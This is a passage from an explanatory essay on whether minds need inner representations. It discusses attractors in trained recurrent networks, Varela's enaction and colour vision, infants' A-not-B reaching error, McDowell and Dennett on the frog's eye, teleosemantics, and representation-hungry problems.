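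The first object is gone by the time the agent decides, so something has to preserve a trace of its size. The trace must differ for different sizes, and the decision depends on it. This comes very close to meeting Haugeland's three conditions, yet Beer and Williams could describe the agent entirely with differential equations. A complete dynamical explanation is therefore not evidence that there are no representations.

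### Attractors in trained networks

Engineers now train networks that raise the same questions. In a *recurrent* neural network, the activity at each step depends on the previous step's activity and the new input, so the network moves through a state space, often with hundreds of dimensions. Training produces a network that does the task but doesn't reveal how the network does it. David Sussillo and Omri Barak suggested in 2013 that researchers could find out by looking for the network's resting states. If F(x) is the direction and speed of change in state x, a computer can search for states in which ½|F(x)|² is zero or nearly zero. This is the same step as setting the velocity and acceleration of the governor's arms to zero, and it also finds both attractors and unstable resting states.

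One of their networks had three inputs, each of which occasionally sent a positive or negative pulse, and three outputs, each of which had to keep showing the sign of the latest pulse on the matching input. The search found eight attractors, one for each combination of signs, arranged like the corners of a cube. Between them lay unstable resting states that channelled the activity from one corner to another when a new pulse came. Each attractor corresponds to a particular set of past pulses and determines the outputs after those pulses have ended. It is hard to deny that such an attractor works as a memory, and it is a representation by both Bechtel's standard and Haugeland's.

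Sussillo, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a different arrangement in 2019, in networks trained to judge whether a review was favourable. The networks' attractors formed an almost continuous line. Positive words pushed the activity one way along the line and negative words pushed it the other, while neutral words had little lasting effect, so the position on the line served as a running total of the review's sentiment.

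More recently, researchers have used the method to study behaviour. In "Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks", published in *Nature* in 2025, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained networks of one to four units to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six tasks that involved learning from rewards. These networks often predicted the choices better than the usual psychological models did. The state of a one-unit network is a single number, so a graph can show how much each outcome changes it from any starting point. An attractor is a point where the change is zero and towards which nearby values move. The researchers could compare these graphs directly with the curves produced by older theories of learning. However, the networks were matched to behaviour, and a brain could produce the same choices by other means.

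## Embodiment: colour vision and infants' reaching

Van Gelder denied that the governor's arms represent the engine's speed, but he accepted that the engine has a speed for them to respond to. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch questioned a similar assumption about perception, that the world comes already divided into features such as edges, distances and colours. They argued that most of cognitive science makes this assumption and takes perceiving to be the recovery of these features in an inner description. They thought that what counts as a feature for an animal depends on its body and on what it has done with that body.

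They called their alternative *enaction*: through its history of acting on its surroundings, a creature brings about the world of distinctions that matter to it. Like Dreyfus, they thought that nobody could list in advance everything that might be relevant to a task such as driving through a city, although a designer can do so for chess. Varela and colleagues concluded that a driver's world is not there to be copied before the driving starts. (Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, whose book *Radicalizing Enactivism* Froese (2014) reviewed, later argued that basic minds have no content at all.)

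On this account, perception consists in guiding action, and thinking grows out of repeated patterns of sensing and moving. One of the book's examples is an experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and let them into the light only under controlled conditions. Some kittens could walk around, each harnessed to a small carriage in which another kitten rode, so both saw much the same things. After a few weeks, the walkers behaved normally, while the riders bumped into objects and fell over edges as if they were blind.

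Varela and colleagues took the kitten experiment to show that animals see objects by visually guiding their actions, not by extracting features. It does show that kittens need to move to learn to use their eyes. But they might need to move to learn which inner representation of a ledge goes with which step, so the experiment does not show what that learning produces in the brain.

### Bittorio, a ring of eighty cells

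Varela's simplest example of enaction is a computer simulation called Bittorio. *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation* (Varela, 1988), presented at a meeting about the immune system, first described it. Bittorio is a ring of 80 cells, each in state 0 or state 1. All the cells update together at each time step, and each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. These three states have eight possible combinations, so an eight-digit binary number specifies the whole rule.

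Starting from a random arrangement, the ring behaves in one of four ways, depending on the rule. The cells may all end up in the same state, form a fixed pattern of 0s and 1s, form a pattern that repeats in a cycle, or keep changing with no visible order.

Varela then put the ring into a "soup" of random 0s and 1s. When a cell meets one of these digits, it takes on that value, so the encounter changes the cell only if the digit differs from its current state. If the ring is uniform or disordered, these changes leave no visible trace. But if it has settled into a fixed or repeating pattern, a single change can move it to a different stable pattern.

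Under the rule 10010000, one disturbance changes the pattern and a second one at the same cell changes it back. The ring is therefore in a new pattern only after an odd number of disturbances, and Varela called it an "odd sequence recognizer". Under another rule, 01101110, the pattern changes only if two disturbances in a row reach the same place. Nobody programmed either ring to detect these sequences. Varela argued that they became significant for the ring because of how it was organised and how it interacted with its surroundings, and he considered this a minimal form of interpretation.

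A lamp with a push-button switch also ends up in a different state after an odd number of presses, and few people would say that it interprets them. Varela would answer that the lamp's designer decided what a press means, while the ring's sensitivity to odd sequences came from its own organisation. The two did come about differently, but that does not make the ring's response any more like understanding.

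Nothing in the ring uses the new pattern, either. Bittorio just stays in it until the next disturbance, whereas in Beer's simulated agents a trace of a past event determined what the agent did next. Bittorio's pattern therefore lacks the user that Bechtel required of a representation, and the example cannot show that a creature that does use such traces has no representations.

The ring also doesn't create the fact it responds to. An observer who didn't know the ring's rule could still count the disturbances a cell has met and tell whether the number is odd. The rule determines which facts about the soup make a lasting difference to the ring. Bittorio therefore supports the claim that an organism's make-up *selects* what matters to it. The book makes the stronger claim that the organism's world does not exist ready-made, and its main evidence is colour.

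### Why colour is hard to find in surfaces

Human eyes contain three types of colour receptor, or cone. They respond most strongly to light at wavelengths of about 560, 530 and 440 nanometres, and vision scientists call them L, M and S for long, middle and short. According to the opponent-process theory, which the book adopts, the visual system combines their responses in three channels:

- a brightness channel adds L, M and S;
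- a red-green channel takes the difference between L and M;
- a yellow-blue channel takes the difference between L and M together and S.

This explains some facts about how colours look. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish because the two difference channels can signal red and yellow at once. Nothing looks both reddish and greenish because the red-green channel cannot be on both sides of its balance point at once. We see pure yellow, with no hint of red or green, when the red-green channel is balanced and the other channel signals yellow.

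Someone who thinks colours are properties of surfaces will probably identify them with *reflectance*, the percentage of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. Varela and colleagues object that reflectances don't have the structure that colours have. One surface may reflect more long-wave light than another, but no reflectance is the opposite of another in the way that red is the opposite of green, and reflectances don't divide into "pure" ones and mixtures. They also point out that people see colours where there is no surface, as in the sky, in dreams, and in the afterimage left by a bright light.

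Colour also cannot simply be the light that reaches the eye. Suppose a leaf reflects 20% of long-wave light and 40% of middle-wave light. In daylight with 100 units of each, it sends 20 and 40 units to the eye and looks green. Under a reddish lamp that gives 300 units of long-wave light and 100 of middle-wave light, it sends 60 and 40. More long-wave than middle-wave light now reaches the eye, yet in an ordinary scene the leaf still looks more or less green, an effect called *colour constancy*.

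The visual system can achieve colour constancy by comparing neighbouring areas. A sheet of white paper that reflects 80% of all light sends 80 units of long-wave light and 80 of middle-wave light in daylight, and 240 and 80 under the lamp. In both cases the leaf sends a quarter as much long-wave light as the paper and half as much middle-wave light.

Comparison can also produce colours that nobody would predict from the light alone. The book describes a demonstration in which two projectors show identical checkerboard slides of black, white and grey on the same screen, one through a red filter. When the images line up, the squares are different shades of pink. Turning one slide by 90 degrees makes yellow, blue and green squares appear among the red and pink ones, although the only light on the screen is still white and red.

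Colour constancy and the checkerboard both count against equating colour with the light reaching the eye, but only the checkerboard also counts against equating it with surface reflectance. In the leaf example, a visual system would recover a stable property of the surface by comparing neighbouring areas, whereas the same kind of comparison makes parts of the checkerboard's white screen look green.

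### Two, three or four receptors

Other animals make different comparisons. Dogs have two types of cone, most people have three, and goldfish and many birds have four. The number of types limits how many independent ways colours can differ. An animal with two types may be unable to distinguish surfaces that look quite different to a person, and a bird can probably distinguish surfaces that look the same to us. Honeybees have three receptor types, as people do, but their range extends into the ultraviolet. Varela and colleagues call these colour spaces "incommensurable" and consider none of them more correct than the others.

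According to the book, natural selection only removes animals that cannot survive and reproduce, and does not require the best possible match with the world. Many different ways of seeing are good enough for survival and reproduction, so evolution need not have pushed all these eyes towards a single correct account.

The book also rejects the opposite view, that brains project colours onto a colourless world, partly on cultural evidence. English has separate words for green and blue, while the Tarahumara language of northern Mexico has one word that covers both. English speakers exaggerate the difference between colours near the boundary between green and blue, and Tarahumara speakers do not. But this shows only that a community can influence how its members judge colours, which someone who thinks colours are in the head could accept.

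The other reason is biological. Many flowers have patterns that are visible only in ultraviolet light. Varela and colleagues argue that these patterns and bees' ability to see them evolved together, rather than the patterns coming first. Plants need pollinators and bees need food, so the bees' ancestors helped to shape the world that bees now see. Lars Chittka questioned this history in 1996. He compared the receptors of many insects and their relatives and concluded that ultraviolet, blue and green receptors existed long before flowers. If he is right, flowers adapted to insects' eyes, which changed relatively little.

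Flowers would look different if insects had evolved different eyes, which supports the view that animals help to make their environments. But it doesn't follow that the pattern on a flower depends on any bee seeing it now. A camera with the right filter can photograph the pattern in a field without bees.

### Can colours be surface properties after all?

The philosophers Alex Byrne and David Hilbert defended the surface view in "Color Realism and Color Science" (2003). They identified a colour with a *type* of reflectance rather than a single reflectance. Two green surfaces may reflect light differently at particular wavelengths yet affect the three cone types in much the same way. Both have reflectances of the type that is green. People group these surfaces together because of how human eyes work, but each surface has its reflectance whether or not anyone is looking.

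They also answer the objection about red and green. In their view, vision represents a surface as having a balance of hues, and the red-green balance corresponds roughly to whether the surface would excite the L cones or the M cones more. A surface cannot excite each type more than the other, which is why nothing looks reddish-green. For lights and transparent things, they use a broader property that includes the light a thing emits or lets through, and they treat afterimages as illusions.

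This view allows different animals to be right about different things. A goldfish and a person looking at the same pebble would each detect a different type that its surface belongs to. Varela and colleagues considered and rejected the idea that animals have different perspectives on one world, because it treats the world as given in advance. But the facts about receptors fit that idea as well as they fit enaction.

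People with normal colour vision disagree about which light is pure green, with no trace of blue or yellow, and their choices range from about 490 to 520 nanometres. If, as the surface view holds, a surface is either pure green or not, some of these people must be wrong, and there seems to be no way to find out which. Byrne and Hilbert accept this awkward consequence. A defender of enaction can say more simply that there is no further fact about who is right.

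Even if the enactive view of colour is right, colour's dependence on the organism changes what visual states represent but doesn't exclude representation. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people, so being poisonous depends on the body of whoever eats it. A dog can still be wrong about whether a piece of chocolate is safe to eat. The same could be true of colour. If "green" means something like "apt to look a certain way to creatures like us in daylight", a state of the visual system could still represent a jacket as green, and could misrepresent its colour under a shop's odd lighting.

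Error about colour would be impossible only if each act of seeing determined what colour a thing has. Varela and colleagues don't say that, since they tie colour to a long biological and cultural history. Their account of the channels also relies on states that "signal" red or yellow and guide what the animal does. They could say these states are representations only in the weak sense that Varela accepted, but it is hard to see what their explanation of colour vision would lose if someone called them representations in Bechtel's sense.

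### Reaching for the wrong lid

The developmental psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith applied similar ideas to a mistake that infants make. An experimenter hides a toy under a lid at place A, and an infant of about eight to ten months reaches for it and finds it. The experimenter and infant repeat this several times. Then, while the infant watches, the experimenter hides the toy at a nearby place B. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches to A again. Most infants stop making this *A-not-B error* by about twelve months.

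Jean Piaget, who discovered the error, took it as evidence that young infants do not yet separate the toy from the action of finding it. An older child knows that the toy exists at B independently of what anyone does.

In a series of experiments that Smith and colleagues (1999) report in *Knowing in the context of acting*, infants made the same error when there was no hidden toy. The experimenter drew attention to one of two lids in plain view, let the infant reach for it, repeated this several times, and then drew attention to the other lid. According to Clearfield and Diedrich (2006), infants typically then look at the second object but grab the first. A mistaken belief about hidden things cannot explain this error, because nothing is hidden.

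Thelen and Smith then tried changing the infant's body between the A trials and the B trials. In one experiment, infants sat while they reached to A, and an adult stood them up just before the switch to B. Spencer and Schöner (2003), in *Bridging the representational gap in the dynamic systems approach to development*, report that infants of eight to ten months were then much less likely to reach to A. In another experiment, described in Smith and Thelen's 2003 review, infants wore small wrist weights for either the A trials or the B trials, but not both. These infants did not make the error and performed like infants two or three months older.

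The simpler explanation of the error is that an infant who has reached to A several times has acquired a habit tied to the feel of that movement. When the infant stands, or the arm becomes lighter, the next reach feels different from the earlier ones, and the habit has less influence. If infants made the error because they did not understand that objects persist, it would be very odd for standing up to prevent it.

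### A field of possible reaches

Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, turned this explanation into a mathematical model. The model consists of an *activation field*, which gives every possible direction of reaching a level of activation that changes over time. The infant reaches in the direction with the most activation. Schöner, in *Dynamic Field Theory*, writes the general equation for such a field as:

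τ du(x,t)/dt = −u(x,t) + h + S(x,t) + ∫ w(x − x′) σ(u(x′,t)) dx′

- u(x,t) is the activation for direction x at time t, and τ sets how quickly it changes.
- h is a negative number, the resting level to which activation returns when nothing is happening.
- S(x,t) is the input. In this task it has three parts: the sight of the two lids, the cue when someone hides the toy or taps a lid, and a memory left by earlier reaches.
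- The integral adds up the influence of every other direction x′. The function σ makes only the active directions count, and w makes them excite their neighbours and inhibit directions further away.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the model produces the error. The sight of the lids adds 2 units of activation at both A and B, the memory of earlier reaches adds 2 at A, and the cue adds 7 at B while it lasts. When activation at one place rises above zero, local excitation adds another 4 there and inhibition subtracts 3 at the other place. The table gives the level towards which activation moves in each case.

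| | A during the cue | B during the cue | A after the delay | B after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger infant (h = −8) | −7 | 5 | −4 | −6 |
| Older infant (h = −5) | −4 | 8 | −4 | 1 |

During the cue, activation is higher at B than at A in both infants. When the cue ends, the older infant's activation at B falls from 8 to 1 but stays above zero, so the excitation continues to sustain a peak there. The younger infant's activation at B falls below zero, loses that support, and drops to −6. The memory of earlier reaches leaves activation at A at −4, which is higher than at B, so the younger infant reaches to A.

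The model thus explains development by a change in the resting level. It can also explain the effect of posture and weights. If standing up makes the memory of the earlier reaches irrelevant, the younger infant's activation at A settles at −6 too. Activation is then equal at both places, and whatever remains of the cue's effect can lead the infant to reach towards B.

### Memory and eye contact

Other psychologists explain the same error as a failure of memory. In Yuko Munakata's 1998 model, reaching to A strengthens connections in a neural network, leaving a *latent* trace that favours A. The network stores the new place by keeping certain units active, and in young infants this *active* trace is too weak to overcome the latent one. The error also depends on the delay before reaching, as one would expect if memory were at fault. Adele Diamond found in 1985 that infants of seven and a half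 months made the error after less than two seconds, while those close to twelve months made it only after more than ten.

The posture experiments don't distinguish between this account and Thelen's, because adults also tend to remember things better in the setting where they learned them, and an infant's posture may be part of the setting. The two models are also very similar. Both explain the error as a competition between a lasting effect of past reaches and a short-lived effect of the latest cue. In Thelen's model, both effects also belong to the system that plans the movement, which is why changing the arm matters.

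In *Looking closely at infants*, a commentary on the 2001 paper, Diamond raised a more basic objection. She argued that Thelen and Smith's procedure differs from the standard A-not-B task in several important ways, and that they dismissed the role of the prefrontal cortex too easily. Monkeys with damage to that region make a similar error. If she is right about the procedure, infants might reach for the wrong visible lid and search in the wrong hiding place for different reasons.

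József Topál and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2008. The adult in these studies usually looks at the infant, smiles and talks while hiding the toy, and they suggested that infants take this as a lesson, roughly that toys of this kind belong under A. When the experimenter hid the toy without these signals, the proportion of errors among ten-month-olds fell from 81% to 41%.

That is a large difference, but infants made the error on 41% of trials without any lesson, so something else must cause it in those cases. John Spencer, Evelina Dineva and Smith replied that a field model produces the same results if eye contact and speech make the infant pay more attention to the place where the toy is. This is plausible, but fitting a rival's results after they are known gives the model little support. The social account does not obviously explain why wrist weights should help.

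### Are the peaks representations?

Thelen and her colleagues were reluctant to call anything in their model a representation, for a reason Newton (2003) quotes in *Representation in Theories of Embodied Cognition*. They wrote that representations in the original sense are symbols, distinct from the processes that operate on them, and that the model has none. In a looser sense, any inner event that helps to cause behaviour is a representation, but then a sore knee represents the fall that caused it, and the word means nothing.

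The older infant's peak at B lies between these two extremes. The sore knee may change how someone walks, but it doesn't help them deal with a fall that is over. The peak stays in place when the toy is under the lid and the experimenter has stopped pointing to it, and it guides the hand to the toy. If the peak had been slightly to one side, the hand would have gone slightly to that side too. The peak therefore meets Haugeland's three conditions about as well as the navigator's mark on the chart does, though it is neither a symbol nor separate from the process that controls the reach.

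Spencer and Schöner, who later used field models, accepted the term "representation". Schöner had co-written the 2001 paper. They define a *representational state* as a pattern of neural activation that presents an event to the nervous system again after the input that specified the event has gone. They joked that the idea might be giving palpitations to readers who knew the dynamic approach. The older infant's peak is a representation by this definition, but activation that ends with the cue is not. Dineva and Schöner (2017) likewise describe their activation fields as "representing reaching direction".

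Newton herself reached a different compromise, arguing that stored neural patterns are only traces, which acquire content when someone uses them in doing something. A memory of the sea at Fire Island, for example, may come to stand for next year's holiday when a person is deciding whether to rent a cottage by a lake instead. On this view, an infant's memory of reaching to A would have no content between trials, but would acquire some when the infant reaches again.

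It is still unclear what that content would be. The younger infant's activation at A could be a false representation of where the toy is, or a true representation of where the infant's hand has been going, in which case the infant is merely relying on the wrong information. Only the second reading makes sense in the version without a hidden toy, yet the equation is the same in both versions.

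## McDowell on what the frog's eye tells the frog

It is hard to say what an infant's activation field represents, and the same problem arises for much simpler animals. Philosophers usually discuss it using the frog, which snaps at almost any small moving object. In 1994 John McDowell used the frog to argue that only the whole animal, and nothing inside it, can learn about its surroundings. His example comes from an experiment at MIT.

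### What excites the fibres

A frog seems not to notice things that keep still. It will starve among motionless food, yet it leaps at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, investigated how much of this selection takes place in the eye itself. (Humberto Maturana later worked with Varela on the ideas behind enaction.)

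They laid a frog on a cork platform and placed a fine electrode in its optic nerve, or in the part of the brain where the nerve ends. A grey metal hemisphere faced the frog's eye, and a magnet behind it moved small objects around on its inner surface. Earlier experimenters had mostly used spots of light. This team also showed the frogs things they might want to eat or escape from, and found four main kinds of nerve fibre:

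- *Contrast detectors* respond to a sharp edge, whether it moves or stays still.
- *Convexity detectors* respond to a small dark object with a curved or pointed outline.
- *Moving-edge detectors* respond to any edge, but only while it moves.
- *Dimming detectors* respond when the light falls.

A typical convexity detector covers a patch of the scene about 7 degrees across, roughly the width of four fingers at arm's length. A dark square wider than the patch produced no response when a straight edge entered first, but a good response when a corner did. The detector responded most strongly to objects about half as wide as the patch, and more to jerky movement than to smooth movement.

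In another test, the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, and the convexity detectors did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the response was excellent. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the response disappeared.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", which goes a little beyond their evidence. They recorded from frogs that were lying still, so they showed what excites the fibres but not that the fibres make a frog snap. Philosophers generally assume that the fibres do this, and the frog's feeding habits make the assumption plausible.

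### Dennett's press secretary

McDowell was replying to Dennett, who had distinguished two levels at which we can describe a mind. At the personal level, a woman sees a cat on a chair. At the subpersonal level, cells in her retina respond to light and other parts of her brain detect edges. She knows about the cat but not about the edge detection.

In *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, Dennett illustrates the gap between the levels with an experiment by James Lackner and Merrill Garrett. People wearing headphones attended to one ear, where they heard ambiguous sentences such as "He put out the lantern to signal the attack." At the same time, some of them received "He extinguished the lantern" in the other ear. They could not report what the second voice had said, but they tended to interpret the ambiguous sentence to match it. Some part of them had processed the meaning of words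 they were not aware of hearing.

Dennett's explanation is that different parts of the brain have access to different information. Perceptual processes send some of their results to a short-term memory store, which he calls M. The component that produces speech can draw only on M, much as a White House press secretary can announce only what other officials pass on. A person is conscious, roughly, of what reaches M. Information that doesn't reach M can still influence behaviour, as the second voice did.

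On this account, the content of a brain event depends on what the event does for the whole animal. Dennett therefore preferred to reword the 1959 paper's title as "what the frog's eye tells the frog", which Michael Arbib had suggested to him.

He also compared seeing to having a *presentiment*, such as the sudden feeling that someone is looking over your shoulder. In his example, it occurs to him that there are pages in front of him because his visual system has supplied the thought. This thought differs from an ordinary hunch mainly because many related thoughts come before and after it.

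### How the frog gets into the act

McDowell's reply, "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (reprinted in full in Noë and Thompson's *Vision and Mind*, 2002), begins with this comparison. If the woman says "That cat is asleep", her thought is about one particular cat, because that cat is in front of her. A presentiment would give her only the thought that some cat of a certain kind, in a certain place, is asleep.

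Dennett could add that the cat obviously caused the presentiment. But McDowell doubts that a visual system could supply this information. The system may reliably distinguish rooms with cats from rooms without them, but it cannot check what caused its own input. If it attached the note "this message was caused by the fact it reports" to every message, the false ones would carry the note too.

The comparison with presentiments is more plausible in some cases than in others. Miguens (2010), in *A crítica de Mcdowell à concepção dennettiana da percepção*, discusses an example from Dennett's later work, in which someone enters a room papered with hundreds of identical pictures of Marilyn Monroe. The person can see only a few pictures clearly at a time, yet sees at once that the pictures cover the wall. Dennett concludes that seeing this is judging it to be so. McDowell would insist that the wall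 itself is in view. He could still accept that the brain supplies a judgement about the unclear parts, as long as seeing the wall did not consist in making that judgement.

McDowell's argument about the frog does not depend on how seeing feels. When the eye "tells" the brain something, one part of the frog sends a signal to another part, and McDowell asks how the frog itself is involved. Dennett's answer for people relies on the machinery of speech, which frogs do not have. A frog perceives its pond rather than its nerves, and McDowell finds it "merely ludicrous" to suppose that it perceives by gaining access to its own inner messages.

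He therefore separates two metaphors. In one, the eye tells the brain things. In the other, the environment tells the frog things, by making its features apparent to an animal with the right eyes. Behind the second metaphor there is a literal truth, that the frog becomes informed of something. McDowell finds no literal truth of this kind behind the first, so the content that scientists ascribe to parts of the brain is only "as if" content. (Searle's "as if" covers lawns and reflexes, and his test is whether a state could become conscious.)

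McDowell takes his reason from Dennett himself, who called the brain a *syntactic engine*. In such a mechanism, a signal's effects depend on its form, not its meaning. If an electrode produced the same pulses in the frog's optic nerve as a passing fly does, the rest of the brain would respond in the same way. Animals, by contrast, are *semantic engines*, because they live more or less competently among the things they perceive.

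McDowell makes the same point about people in response to Searle's remark that we are all brains in vats, the vat being the skull. He replies that our brains are in vats, and that this is why we should not identify ourselves with them.

### What makes seeing possible, and what seeing is

None of this is an attack on cognitive science. McDowell says we could not make sense of a frog's competence if the frog contained only uniform jelly. He adds that the only way anyone knows to connect an animal's internal machinery with what the animal can do is to describe the machinery as if it interpreted signals. Physiology also constrains such descriptions. Someone who watches a frog feeding might suppose that its eyes inform its brain about bugs. The physiology suggests that they inform it only about small moving specks, so scientists should revise the description.

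He objects to one way of reading the results. An *enabling* explanation tells us what makes it possible for a frog to see a fly. A *constitutive* explanation tells us what seeing a fly is. An account of the larynx helps to explain how people can make promises, for example, but a promise is not a movement of the larynx. In the same way, McDowell thinks that signals in the brain enable a frog to be in touch with its surroundings, but that being in touch does not consist in those signals. (A similar gap separates a state inside a language model from what the whole model believes, if it believes anything.)

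McDowell even allows that Dennett's diagram of M and the speech component may be right. He accepts that people may be conscious because their brains are organised this way, provided that "because" gives a cause and not a definition. Miguens likewise concludes that McDowell objects to a particular idea of perception rather than to cognitive science. She adds that Dennett's theory of belief, which starts from the behaviour of the whole agent, should have led him to agree with McDowell.

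The distinction also helps with an older dispute between Marr and the psychologist James Gibson. Gibson held that animals pick up information about their surroundings directly, without processing it. Marr thought that Gibson had badly underestimated how hard the processing is. On McDowell's reading, both could be right, because Gibson was describing what the animal does and Marr was describing the machinery that lets it do so. In their introduction, Noë and Thompson similarly present Gibson as complaining that proponents of the standard theory mistook the internal conditions that enable vision for vision itself.

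McDowell is less reliable on the frog's eye, which he says hardly processes information and simply reacts to any small moving speck. The photograph test contradicts this, because a speck that moves with its background produces no response. Lettvin and colleagues concluded that the eye's signals are "already highly organized and interpreted". This error doesn't undermine McDowell's argument, since he can accept as much "as if" interpretation as the physiological evidence supports.

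A more serious difficulty is that McDowell moves from the claim that the brain understands nothing to the claim that it has no content. A road map understands nothing either, but it can still show a bridge in the wrong place. McDowell could answer that a map has content only because people use it, and that nobody reads the frog's optic nerve. Anyone who thinks that the nerve's signals literally have content would then have to explain what else gives them content.

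### A fly, a pellet and a function

Defenders of *teleosemantics* look for that source in biological function. Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Karen Neander developed a simple version, in which a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. One thing indicates another if the first varies reliably with the second. The frog's convexity detectors presumably have such a function, because frogs whose fibres responded to insects caught more food and left more offspring than those whose fibres did not. On this theory, fibres that respond when there is no insect misrepresent the scene, just as a short-circuited doorbell misrepresents its button as pressed.

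McDowell's point about syntactic engines does not count against teleosemantics. Its supporters can agree that a signal's form doesn't settle what it means, because they think its history does. Two identical mechanisms could have different functions if they evolved to do different jobs.

The theory faces a problem when an experimenter dangles a dark pellet in front of a frog and the frog snaps at it. Whether anything in the frog has misrepresented the pellet depends on what the signal means, and there are at least three candidate meanings. The table shows when the signal would be correct under each.

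| The frog snaps at | If the signal means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a healthy fly | correct | correct | correct |
| an edible beetle | false | correct | correct |
| a poisonous fly | correct | false | correct |
| a pellet | false | false | correct |

In the ponds where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were edible insects. The fibres helped frogs survive by responding to things that fitted all or nearly all of these descriptions. Fodor argued that natural selection therefore gives no reason to prefer one description to another.

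In Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics, the frog's signal means "food". *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) explains that in her theory a signal passes between a sender and a receiver that evolved to work together, and the receiver's function determines what the signal is supposed to correspond to. Here the receiver is whatever controls the snap. Snapping helps the frog only if it brings in something nourishing, so the signal is supposed to correspond to food, and it is false when the pellet triggers it.

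Neander preferred to say that the frog represents a "small dark moving thing", because that is what its visual system can detect. The nutritional value of a fly makes no difference to the fibres. This view fits the way biologists describe the eye, but it has the odd implication that a frog could fill its stomach with pellets and represent every one of them correctly.

Millikan's choice also has an odd result. Suppose an injury makes the convexity detectors respond to a large pale slug that happens to be good to eat. On her account the signal is correct, even though the eye is malfunctioning.

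Perhaps nothing settles the question, because the frog never treats food and small dark moving things differently. McDowell still faces the problem when he considers the whole animal. He says the frog learns, at best, that a "bug-like object" is nearby, a description that also fits a pellet. He reaches this answer by asking what a frog needs to know to live as it does and what its eyes can detect. Millikan gives more weight to the first consideration and Neander to the second.

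### Hutto and Myin's hard problem

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept nearly all of the teleosemantic account but reject its conclusion. They agree that states inside animals vary reliably with features of the environment, and that evolution selected those states because they guide useful behaviour. But they argue that a state can have this function without the further function of "saying that 'things stand thus and so'". A heart that stops pumping has failed, but it has not made a false claim. They ask why we should describe a frog's optic nerve differently when it responds to a pellet. The *hard problem of content*, as they call it, is to explain how states that can be true or false arise from covariation and function.

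Hutto and Myin's own view, set out in *Evolving Enactivism*, is that simple minds are directed at things without representing them. They call this directedness *Ur-intentionality*. On this view, the frog targets flies, but nothing in it has content, which appears only in creatures with social practices such as language. Hutto and Myin count it as an advantage that they no longer have to solve the hard problem of content for simple minds, but this is a real advantage only if the problem has no solution.

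Mann and Pain think that Millikan has solved the part of the problem that concerns truth. In her theory, function establishes a rule that pairs each possible signal with a state of the world, rather than just being a further condition added to covariation. A honeybee's dance, for example, varies with the direction and distance of a food source, and the rule assigns a place to every dance, including dances that no bee has performed before. If there is no food at that place, the dance is false, and its falsity explains why the bees that follow it find nothing. No such rule pairs heartbeats with states of the world, so a heartbeat can't be false.

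The frog's brain contains a rule of this kind for location. Lettvin and colleagues found that the fibres end in the brain in the same order as the points on the retina that feed them, so they form a map of what is in front of the eye. In the 1940s the biologist Roger Sperry had turned frogs' eyes upside down. When he showed these frogs a lure above them, they struck downwards, as the map predicts, and they did not learn to correct the mistake.

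We can describe this error without deciding between "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing", because on every reading the signal gives the wrong location for the lure. Hutto and Myin could say that the signal misdirects the frog without being false. But to explain why the frog strikes downwards, they would have to use the same pairing of signals with places. It is hard to see what more a signal would need to be false about where the lure is. If this is right, some of the content in the frog's brain is literal, although McDowell can still say that the frog, not its brain, sees the lure.

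Hutto and Myin also require that content present its object in a particular way. Someone can believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens did, even though they were the same man. Hutto and Myin follow Fodor in arguing that natural selection cannot produce such differences. Mann and Pain answer that a theory of content doesn't need them, because Millikan can explain cases like Twain's in another way. This answer works for two names of one man, but "food" and "small dark moving thing" don't always apply to the same things, since a pellet is small, dark and moving but isn't food. Mann and Pain therefore still need Millikan's appeal to the receiver to choose between the two descriptions.

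In *The Hard Problem of Content*, Miłkowski (2015) accuses Hutto and Myin of applying a double standard to minds and language. He argues that if they held words to the standard they set for frogs, they would have to deny that language has meaning, and if they relaxed the standard, they would have to accept representations in simple minds. Hutto and Myin can reply that speakers correct one another, which gives words a standard of correctness that a frog's signals lack. But correcting someone normally means treating what they said as false, and it is not obvious how people could have started doing that if none of them could yet represent anything.

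## Rats planning routes, and the case for keeping representations

The governor, Brooks's robots and the frog all respond to something present that they can detect. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio based their 1994 reply to the anti-representationalists on this fact. They were willing to grant that such systems work without representations, but denied that anyone could generalise from them to minds, because the systems never face the problems that had made representations seem necessary.

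Clark and Toribio called those problems *representation-hungry*. A problem is of this kind if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It involves reasoning about things that are absent or non-existent, or about how things would be if something were different.
2. It requires the agent to respond to a property whose instances have no simple physical feature in common.

Buying coffee beans for tomorrow's breakfast meets the first condition, since tomorrow's coffee sends no signal to the senses. Facchin illustrates the second with the Pope's belongings. His ring, robes and staff all reflect light into the eye, but nothing in the light marks them as his. Clark and Toribio argued that to treat such different things alike, a system must first map them all to one inner state, which then stands in for the property they share. They called such properties "abstract", but not in the everyday sense, since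 the number 3 sends no signal and so counts as absent on their definition.

One of Clark and Toribio's examples concerns macaques. Support from a high-ranking female often decides a fight, and she tends to support monkeys who groom her. Other macaques avoid fighting a monkey they have seen grooming such a female, even long after the grooming has ended. Clark and Toribio thought that a good explanation would, at first sight, have to mention memories of the grooming and some representation of rank. They said that an explanation without representations was missing, but did not call one inconceivable. In *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, Schlosser describes the appeal to representation-hungry cases as a standard reply to radical versions of embodied cognition.

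The macaques are not a very strong case. Facchin points out that closely affiliated monkeys spend much of their time near each other, and that dominant monkeys often behave in ways that even untrained people can recognise. A macaque might simply associate one monkey with another, and its behaviour alone does not show whether it does this or keeps some record of ranks. While a rat is working out where to go, researchers can record from cells that may be involved.

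### Cells that fire in particular places

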